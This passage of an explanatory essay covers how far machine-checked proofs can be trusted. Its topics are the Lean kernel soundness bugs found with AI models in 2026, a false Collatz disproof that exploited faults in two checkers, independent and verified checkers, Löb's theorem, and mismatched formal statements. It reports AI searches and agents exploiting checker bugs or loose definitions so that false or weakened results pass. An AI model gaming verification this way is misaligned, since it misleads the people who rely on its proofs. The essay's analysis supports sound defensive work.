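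Neither design helps if the kernel itself has a bug, so the kernel's size matters. Paulson complains that Lean and Rocq put too much into theirs. A designer who wants recursive functions, for example, can build them into the kernel or derive them outside it from a few basic axioms. Deriving them is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Isabelle's developers chose to derive them, but Paulson says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that HOL Light and HOL4 have had fewer.

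*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) states that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. To make the kernel faster in Lean 4, the developers added arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for more complicated data types, and these features introduced soundness bugs.

### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a false theorem in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. But on 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug was useful only to a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had easier ways to get a false proof accepted.

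Three days later Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust.

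*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated faults. When the official kernel processed certain data type definitions, it dropped one part of the definition before checking it. The older version of nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check. The disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, placed in the part that the kernel ignored. Bailey's project had fixed nanoda's fault the week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen a report of the fault.

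Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. The fault was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. It also affected lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, because he had copied the design of that part from the official kernel.

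Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers look for more bugs with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The release notes for version 4.33, published on 10 August (Lean, 2026), list five soundness faults, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could still make the official kernel accept a false proof even when a user exported the proof and rechecked it in a separate process.

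Searches in August with OpenAI's internal models found three more ways to prove False, described in the release notes for Lean 4.34 (Lean, 2026). In the first, the kernel's result for a query could depend on earlier queries. nanoda rejected the bogus proofs that exploited this. The second exploited a missing check in the official kernel, and nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. The third relied on a fault in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while the kernel runs, so it did not affect checkers built without that runtime. This brings the total to at least eight soundness faults in about two months, all now fixed.

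A bogus proof can pass in Lean without a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that exploited an error in ordinary compiled code.

### What a search does to the evidence

All of these kernel faults required specially constructed input, which an engineer making an honest mistake is very unlikely to produce. They therefore barely weaken the evidence from a proof written in good faith. The bugs matter more for AI-generated proofs. Lean's manual distinguishes "honest" proofs, whose writers want a valid result, from "malicious" ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An AI system can produce a proof that exploits a bug without any wish to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever the checker accepts will keep such a proof as readily as a valid one.

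The effect appears in P(accepted | false), the denominator of the odds formula. Suppose that each attempt to prove a false claim has one chance in two million of getting past the checker. If a program makes *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)ᴺ.

This is about 1 in 2,000 for 1,000 attempts and 39 per cent for a million. Even if the program were certain to find a valid proof of any true claim, acceptance after a million attempts would multiply the odds that the claim is true by only about 2.5, compared with a million for the engineers' single proof about the gate.

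This calculation treats each attempt as a separate lottery ticket, which is too kind to the checker. A bug is a fixed feature of the code. Once a search has found a proof of False, it can prove any claim it likes with no further luck. A better approximation is therefore

The probability that the checker accepts a false proof is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the kernel has a usable fault, that the search finds the fault if it exists, and that the search submits a proof that uses it once found.

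With invented values of 10, 50 and 1 per cent, the chance that a false claim gets an accepted proof is 1 in 2,000. If a true claim has a 50 per cent chance of getting one, acceptance raises even odds to 1,000 to 1. In late July 2026, though, the official kernel did have usable faults that the strongest models could find, so the first two factors were close to 1 and acceptance would have raised even odds to only 50 to 1. If the search had also submitted every exploit it found, true and false claims would have been equally likely to pass, and acceptance would have been no evidence.

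The last factor is the hardest to judge. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He dismisses some reported cases as publicity stunts. But AI agents have already passed dozens of Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a badly written definition, which suggests that they will use a loophole when it is easy to find. Kernel bugs are harder to find, but they become easier to find as models improve.

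For the purchasing agent, odds of 1,000 to 1 would leave about a 0.1 per cent chance that the theorem is false. Multiplied by the 20 per cent risk of overspending without a proof, this contributes 0.02 percentage points to the risk, far less than the 1 point from doubt about the bank. If acceptance were no evidence, the chance would be 50 per cent and would contribute 10 points, more than all the other assumptions together. The buyer should therefore ask who or what wrote the proof. The argument about the gate is short enough for an engineer to read, and doing so would largely remove the doubt about the theorem.

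### What a second checker adds

When nobody can read the proof, the obvious precaution is to run a second checker. This helps less if both checkers fail for the same reasons.

Let *q* be the chance that either checker, on its own, accepts a proof of a false claim, and suppose a false claim has got past the first checker. With probability *c*, the cause is a fault that both checkers share, so the second accepts the proof too. Otherwise, the second checker has only its usual chance *q* of accepting it. The chance that both accept is then

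*q* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*].

If *q* is one in two million and a true claim has a 50 per cent chance of getting an accepted proof, even odds change as follows.

| Share of failures due to a common fault (*c*) | Chance that both accept a false claim | Odds after both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 trillion to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 million to 1 |
| 0.33 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 million to 1 |
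| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 million to 1 |

Almost all of the benefit disappears once the checkers share a noticeable fraction of their faults. Selsam's work led to six fixes in the official kernel by the start of August and three more afterwards, some of them for mistakes that did not affect soundness. One of the nine mistakes also affected nanoda, which gives a crude estimate of about 0.1 for *c*. At that value, the second checker improves the odds by a factor of ten.

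The Collatz disproof shows that two checkers can accept the same false proof even when their faults are unrelated. A search can look for a fault in each checker and then build a proof that exploits both, which random mistakes would almost never do. Lean (2026) noted when releasing the fix that this was easier than usual, because the part of the proof that the kernel ignored could carry an exploit for another checker's bug. Suppose nanoda has a 10 per cent chance of containing a usable fault, and the search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. Running nanoda then makes a successful deception 20 times less likely, which is useful but far short of the factor of two million that independence would give.

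Paulson doubts that the precaution is worthwhile. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed to catch this one. He compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

De Moura replied two days later, in effect, that the precaution had worked as well as anyone could expect. The disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam had found by then. Lean (2026) had argued more generally, in a talk in June, that a disagreement between independent kernels about a proof exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone.

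The August bugs support de Moura's position. An OpenAI agent used one of them to build two bogus proofs that the official kernel accepted and nanoda rejected, which is the kind of case Paulson had not seen. These were deliberate tests, and there is still no well-known example of a second checker exposing a false theorem that people had believed. But the tests resemble the threat that matters for AI-written proofs. This doesn't affect Paulson's argument for small kernels, since a simpler kernel has fewer bugs that another checker could share.

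### Checkers with proofs of their own

Running more checkers lowers the chance that all of them are wrong, but each may still contain mistakes. Another approach is to prove that a checker is correct. Carneiro had been doing this for lean4lean for years, and the work had already exposed one soundness bug in Lean's official kernel. It did not yet cover the data types used in the Collatz disproof. De Moura believes anyone trying to finish the verification would have run into the bug behind that disproof.

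Looking for a quicker way, Breitner asked Claude at the end of July to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in a much simpler logical system. This would have guaranteed each accepted proof separately, without the need to verify the whole checker. The modified program could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. He then supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent.

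The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set. The statement "False" corresponds to the empty set. Whatever con-leche accepts has such a model, so if it accepted a proof of False, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which is impossible. This rules out every programming mistake in the checker's algorithm that could lead to a contradiction, including mistakes nobody has thought of.

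Using Lean's official kernel to check the proof of con-leche's correctness looks circular. An AI model wrote that proof, and the kernel had contained exploitable bugs two months earlier. A later user would be deceived, however, only if con-leche had a fault, its correctness proof depended on a kernel bug that hid the fault, and the proof the user was checking exploited the fault. This is possible, but much less likely than a bug in a checker that nobody has verified.

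The proof is about con-leche's source code, so it does not cover bugs in the compiler or runtime. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then proved with the verification tool Aeneas that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A runtime bug that makes con-leche accept a false proof is unlikely to exist in Rust's runtime as well. However, the two programs share an algorithm and a consistency proof, so a mistake in that proof could affect both. Nanoda is a better second checker to guard against such a mistake because it was designed separately.

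Lean 4.35, released in October 2026, includes all four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. One command reruns a proof through each of them and through a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

The main practical limit on rechecking proofs is now their size. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another recent proof has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers cannot handle projects that large. The longest AI-written proofs are the hardest for people to review and, for now, also the hardest to recheck.

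### What no checker can settle

Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and no amount of programming could remove that assumption. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms. Con-leche checks proofs in Lean's logic, and its own proof is written in Lean. Without an outside assumption, the proof would amount to Lean's logic proving itself consistent, which by Gödel's theorem it could do only if it were inconsistent.

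Such a proof would be no comfort anyway. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory also proves that it is consistent.

Logicians can only prove Lean's logic consistent by assuming that another theory is. Carneiro showed in earlier work that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory stays consistent after adding axioms for certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Hales cites Benjamin Werner's result that set theory and a logic close to Lean's can each be translated into the other, again with the help of such cardinals. A serious contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore probably be a disaster for much of mathematics too.

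The doubt about the axioms is much smaller than the doubt about the software. Mathematicians have used set theory for more than a century without finding a contradiction in its standard axioms, whereas AI models and their users found at least eight soundness faults in Lean's software in one summer. The proof about the purchasing agent's gate needs only addition and induction on whole numbers, so a contradiction in the theory of very large infinite sets would not undermine the argument itself. If the buyer allowed a one-in-a-million chance that even this basic arithmetic is inconsistent, the risk of overspending would rise by 0.00002 percentage points.

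Gödel's theorem causes more trouble for an agent that must decide whether to trust proofs that do not exist yet. The problem comes from Löb's theorem, a related result that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a theory of the kind described above, and P any statement. Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Now add the negation of P to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that P is false, and therefore that T does not prove P. T fails to prove P exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. The negation of P therefore contradicts T, so T proves P.

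Suppose the gate on the purchasing agent's account can replace itself with a better program. The successor will approve a payment only after proving, with the axioms T, that the payment is safe. The gate also uses T, and it must decide whether to hand over control without a list of the payments the successor will consider. To justify the handover, it must prove, for every payment, that if T proves the payment safe, then the payment is safe. But by Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every payment is safe, including one for $5,000. If T is sound, the gate can't prove this, even though the successor is as trustworthy as the gate.

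Researchers at MIRI studied this under the name "Vingean reflection", the general problem of how an agent can justify trusting a successor whose decisions it cannot predict in detail because the successor is more intelligent. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

One partial solution gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is consistent, let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. Consistency is enough for a claim like the spending limit, so a gate that uses T₅ can accept such claims when a successor proves them in T₄. That successor can accept them from one that uses T₃, and so on, but the fifth replacement has only T₀ and cannot approve another of the same kind. A longer list of theories only postpones this, and having each generation reason from weaker axioms than the one before is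 awkward.

Another way around the obstacle is to use probabilities. The reasoners in MIRI's work on logical induction come to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof below a given length, though they never prove that their axioms are consistent. They also learn to rely on their own later probabilities. An agent that acts on high probability rather than proof could trust a successor on these grounds, but it would no longer have a theorem that the successor is safe.

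Engineers who supervise the replacements can avoid this form of the obstacle by assuming that T is consistent, as con-leche's proof does for set theory, and accepting the very small doubt that comes with the assumption. They can also require a separate proof that each new gate keeps spending within $1,000 a day. The old gate then only has to check that proof, and needs no general theorem about future proofs.

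## When the statement proved is not the one intended

Suppose the purchasing agent's engineers define the remaining budget as 1,000 − *s*, where *s* is the day's running total, declared as a natural number (a whole number from 0 upwards). They then prove in Lean that the remaining budget is never negative. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 1,000 − 5,000 equals 0. The theorem is therefore true even of an agent that has spent $5,000, and its proof doesn't need the gate. The proof contains no mistake, so no kernel would reject it.

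### True theorems that miss the point

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses the same subtraction to build a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture. The real conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version states that for every even number *n* from 6 upwards, there are two odd primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. On ordinary integers, this means that *p* + *q* = *n*. On natural numbers, the equation also holds whenever *p* + *q* is smaller than *n*, so the pair 3 and 3 always works. All six of the kernel checks in the current version of Lean accepted the proof. Simple arithmetic exposed the trick, because 3 + 3 equalled *n* for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, which was 6.

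A statement can also be too strong, which is easier to notice. In the Xena post on machine-checked claims, Kevin Buzzard gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's notation:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is stated in Lean as follows: for all *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* in ℕ, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. The real theorem is about positive numbers, but ℕ, the set of natural numbers, includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it because it is false, and anyone who tries will probably find out why. Trying to prove a statement that is too weak doesn't reveal the mistake, because the mistake only makes the proof easier. If an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, and keeps whatever the checker accepts, the errors that survive will tend to be those that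 weaken the statement.

The extreme case is a vacuous theorem, whose assumptions can never all hold. Suppose the engineers' model includes a rule that the running total returns to zero at midnight and another, left over from an earlier draft, that it never falls. An agent that spends money one day and is still running the next can't obey both rules. The engineers could prove that any such agent that obeys both never spends more than $1,000 a day, but they could also prove that it never spends more than $1, because anything follows from a contradiction.

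Other errors come from what the model omits. The proof about the gate treats requests one at a time. Suppose the real gate receives two requests for $100 at the same moment, when the total is $900. Each may pass the check before the gate has added the other to the total, which would then reach $1,100. The theorem is still true of the gate in the model, which cannot behave this way. A similar problem arises when a program is so complicated that the person or AI writing the proof works with a simplified copy, which may leave out the parts that contain the bugs.

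### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Computers can mostly handle the last three, although they may need to be large ones. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. Judging whether the formal statement matches the informal one takes someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

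Some formal statements take much more reading to check than others. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom Math proved a statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry groups. The file containing that statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that fix what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system was able to prove it.

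A formal proof is evidence against some errors in a theorem's definitions, but not all. The classification of finite simple groups states that every such group appears on a certain list. If one of the definitions describes the wrong group, the right group is missing from the list, so the statement is false and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But if a definition is too broad and lets in extra groups, the statement is weaker and can still be proved.

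OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers contains a simpler mismatch. Of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13 per cent, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published the papers before some of the formalisations were complete. He has no reason to think that the rest would fail his tests, but many of the papers have not been tested yet.

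Much smaller projects have the same trouble. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a self-audit that applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind a website written by AI models. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files prove. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed others.

### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

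Autoformalisation is the use of an AI system to translate written mathematics into a formal language. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a Lean version with it. The code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two theorems. For any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. One theorem covers fluid that fills all of space, where it rules out smooth solutions with bounded energy, and the other covers a space that repeats periodically.

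In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the Lean code with the written paper and found that the arguments differed. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But they argue that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of the written one, so Lean's acceptance does not show that the written proof is right. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

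A school exercise illustrates the problem. The task is to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. An OpenAI model was given a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

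One example from the Navier–Stokes paper is an inequality that limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives. The written version uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another function to do this, and the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5. Both proofs split the function into waves and add up the contributions of all frequencies. In the paper, the contributions shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is fast enough to keep the sum finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. The Lean inequality is therefore weaker, and proving it does not verify the paper's sharper one. In another example, a bound involving the fluid's pressure, both the formula and the method of proof differ.

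Neither OpenAI nor Lean's developers appear to have published a reply. They could reply that the Lean proof establishes the theorem whatever the written paper contains. Bastounis and colleagues would agree, but they point out that mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and to reuse the methods, so an unchecked paper could mislead them. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had already found a similar pattern in Anthropic's code. The final statement is right, and requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive. Some intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers they come from, or use different definitions. Asher used AI agents to make the comparisons, and none of the differences Asher investigated established a mathematical error.

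A mistranslated proof matters much less to the buyer of the purchasing agent than a mistranslated statement. If the engineers' written explanation differs from the Lean proof, the spending limit still holds, as long as the formal statement is the right one. The difference would matter if another team relied on a result that appears only in the written explanation.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop and which no program can solve. In their example, a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, *n* does not exist and *r* is undefined. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member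 of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes *r* to be 1 and accepts the remark. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always determine whether such an *n* exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

This result applies to a translator that must give a correct answer for every text of this kind. A translator could instead decline the hard cases, or ask the writer to prove that *n* exists before using it. Most textbooks don't depend on equations chosen to be undecidable, so the theorem is weak evidence about how well AI systems can translate ordinary mathematics.

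Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks into formal mathematics is better evidence that a verified proof may not prove the intended statement. Hales lists the project among the milestones of 2026, and Meta reported about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised. He could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mainly by using other AI models.

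Such errors could spread if people built on them. Another project that Hales describes aims to translate all known mathematics into code, and its founder, Jared Lichtman, invites people to imagine the next trillion lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, so two teams that rely on the library can make the same mistake even if they write their proofs separately.

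### The Wi-Fi handshake

A gap between proofs contributed to a serious flaw in WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called the four-way handshake, to make a new key for encrypting their traffic from a secret they already share and two fresh random numbers. In 2005 Changhua He and four colleagues published a formal analysis that proved the handshake secure, and nobody found an attack on it for more than a decade.

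In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens described in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to trick a phone into installing the same key twice. The attacker blocks the phone's last message, so the access point resends its previous message. When that message arrives, the phone reinstalls the key and resets the counter that numbers its packets.

The encryption depends on that counter. For each packet, the phone computes a stream of random-looking bits *k* from the key and the packet number. It then combines *k* with the message *m* by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the phone reuses a packet number, it reuses *k*, and an eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets

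(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The stream cancels out, so anyone who knows or can guess one of the messages can read the other. Phones running Android 6 had an even worse flaw, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), because they installed a key made up entirely of zeros.

The 2005 theorem still held. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), a set of slides for a Wi-Fi industry meeting, summarised it as showing that the negotiated key is secret, and the basic attack never reveals the key. Cryptographers had also proved the encryption secure, provided that no packet number is used twice with the same key. But the handshake proof did not cover when a device should install the key, so nobody had proved that the handshake met this condition.

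Repairing the protocol took more than one attempt. Vanhoef and Piessens found in *Release the Kraken* (2018) that attackers could still get devices to reinstall the keys for group messages by combining handshake messages with the messages that manage sleep mode. They recommended a formal model of the whole standard, which runs to more than 3,000 pages. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, later built the first model detailed enough to detect the 2017 attack and used it to prove security properties of the patched protocol. This time the model included sleep mode and the reuse of packet numbers, details that nobody in 2005 knew were necessary.

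### How engineers check a specification

One way to check a specification is to prove things that ought to follow from it. The purchasing agent's engineers could prove that payments of $600 and $400 leave a budget of zero and that the gate would then refuse a payment of $1. To guard against a vacuous theorem, they can describe one ordinary day of spending and prove that it satisfies every assumption. They can also replace the gate with one that approves everything and try to prove the same theorem. If they succeed, the theorem does not depend on the gate. This test would have caught the faulty definition of the remaining budget. These tests cover only the consequences somebody thinks of. An engineer who forgot about subscriptions when defining "spend" will probably forget them again when choosing what to test.

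Searching for counterexamples takes less imagination, because a computer can try thousands of small cases. It would soon find the zeros that refute the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, but it would find no counterexample to Karazoupis's version of Goldbach, because that version is true. The flaw there became clear from looking at the primes the proof supplies and knowing that they should add up to *n*.

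Engineers can also test a specification on past cases whose correct classification they know. The buyer put the chance that the definition of "spend" is wrong at 1 per cent. Suppose a wrong definition would misclassify one payment in 100, and the engineers try the definition on 300 randomly chosen payments from the company's records. A wrong definition would get all 300 right with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the definition makes no mistakes, then by Bayes' rule the buyer's probability that it is wrong falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. But this test can't check how the definition handles a kind of payment the company has never made. The Wi-Fi researchers had the same difficulty in 2005, when there was no known reinstallation attack to test their model against.

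Comparing the formal model with the program line by line helps reveal behaviour the model omits. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs about 89 published algorithms that make language models cheaper to run. An automatic test checks that each proof document accounts for every line of the program's logic, which makes it harder for an agent to prove something about a simplified copy. Another agent then translates the document into Lean and could introduce new mistakes. The test also can't reveal behaviour from outside the program, such as an attacker blocking a message.

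Independent reading can catch all of these errors, but how well it works depends on the readers. Lean provides a tool that lets someone other than the proof's writer supply the statement, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. This stops an AI system from changing the goal unnoticed, though the person who supplies the statement can still get it wrong. A stronger precaution is to have two people formalise the requirement separately and then prove that their versions are equivalent. If the versions aren't equivalent, the attempt will usually show where they disagree, but this method won't catch a misunderstanding that both people share.

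Since human readers are scarce, researchers also use AI models as judges. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) counts a formal statement as faithful only if Lean compiles it and two models from different companies agree that it matches the original. It finds that counting every translation that compiles overstates how many are faithful. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that their errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different companies, and that the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated.

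### Why harm is hard to specify

All of these checks rely on people knowing the right answer in particular cases. They usually do for spending, where most accountants will agree on whether a subscription renewal counts. Many of the properties that people want from AI systems are less clear-cut. Tan notes that an engineering requirement need not be something a computer can evaluate, and that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether a result meets it.

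"Harm" has no agreed formal definition. Suppose the company wants a proof that the agent's purchases harm nobody. The engineers might define a harmful purchase as one that leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. They then have to decide what would otherwise have happened. If the agent switches to a cheaper supplier, the old supplier is worse off than if the agent had renewed the contract, but no worse off than if there had never been a contract. The engineers also have to choose a measure of how well off people are, and decide whether a cleaning fluid that gives one employee a mild headache is harmful if it prevents infections among the others.

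Any delivery could end in a road accident, so a specification that allows no risk of harm would forbid every purchase. The engineers must choose an acceptable probability of harm, which is a moral and political decision as well as a technical one. When testers disagree with the specification about a purchase, they may have found a mistake, or they may have different values.

In the Wi-Fi case, by contrast, everyone agreed that strangers should not be able to read private messages. The difficulty was finding all the technical conditions needed to prevent this. Anyone specifying harm would have to overcome that difficulty as well as the disagreement about what to prevent.

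Engineers can avoid much of this by proving something narrower. A spending limit is precise, and so is a rule against buying anything on a list of banned chemicals. Each rule excludes some harmful purchases and permits others. An agent that obeys both could still buy bleach and an acidic cleaner, ordinary products that give off poisonous chlorine gas when mixed.

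## From the verified program to the machine that runs

If the proof checker is sound and the definition of "spend" is right, the theorem about the purchasing agent's gate is true of the gate's source code. But a compiler translates that code into machine instructions, an operating system loads them, and a processor carries them out. A fault in any of the three could let through a $5,000 payment that the source code forbids.

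### The layers below the source code

A proof about a program needs a semantics, which is a mathematical description of what each construct in the programming language does. Suppose the engineers' semantics treats amounts as ordinary whole numbers, while the real gate, written in C, stores them in 32 bits and can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. If the day's total is $900 and the agent requests a payment of $2,147,483,647, on most machines the sum wraps around to −2,147,482,749, which is less than 1,000, so the gate approves the payment. If the semantics had described 32-bit arithmetic, the proof would have failed and the engineers would have found the mistake.

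The C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard. They mention a case from Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code in isolation. While reorganising some code, its programmers accidentally introduced an undefined operation, which allowed the compiler to replace a safety check with an instruction that does nothing.

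Engineers can replace the assumption that the compiler is correct with a theorem. They have already proved that the source program never exceeds the limit. If they also prove that the compiled program does only what the source program allows, then the compiled program never exceeds the limit either. The new proof assumes that the formal description of the processor's instructions is accurate. Engineers can apply the same method at lower levels of the system.

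| Layer | Assumption | Proof that can replace it | What the new proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | It preserves the program's behaviour | Verify the compiler, check each translation, or verify the machine code directly | The formal description of the instructions is accurate |
| Runtime and libraries | They manage memory and data correctly | Include their machine code in the proof | The operating system supplies memory and input as described |
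| Operating system | It answers requests correctly and keeps other programs out | Verify its kernel | The processor and attached devices behave as described |
| Processor | It carries out each instruction as described | Verify the circuit design | The manufactured chip matches the design |
| Physics | Circuits switch correctly and memory keeps its contents | None | |

Verifying a compiler removes its code from the trusted computing base and adds a description of the processor's instructions. This helps if the description is shorter than the compiler or easier to test. The same description can serve for every program that runs on that kind of processor, so many projects can share the work of checking it.

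*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that replaces several of these assumptions. The proof covers a Linux program on an x86 processor from the moment the operating system starts it until it exits. Because the proof is about machine code, a compiler bug can't undermine it. It still assumes that the operating system grants requests for memory, that nothing outside interferes with the program, and that the processor is the exact model in the developers' test machine.

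The exact processor model matters because the standard C library selects some of its routines to suit the processor. On the test machine, it selected a text-comparison routine with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. On another processor, the same program file might run a different routine that the proof does not cover.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no proof can establish what a physical machine will do, and that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility." He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. People can prove theorems about logical structures, but a program in a computer is part of a physical system, and people learn how physical systems behave from experience, which never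 provides certainty.

In an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a claim that nobody made and questioned the journal's decision to publish him. They wrote that researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs and had applied verification to compilers, operating systems and hardware as well as to abstract programs.

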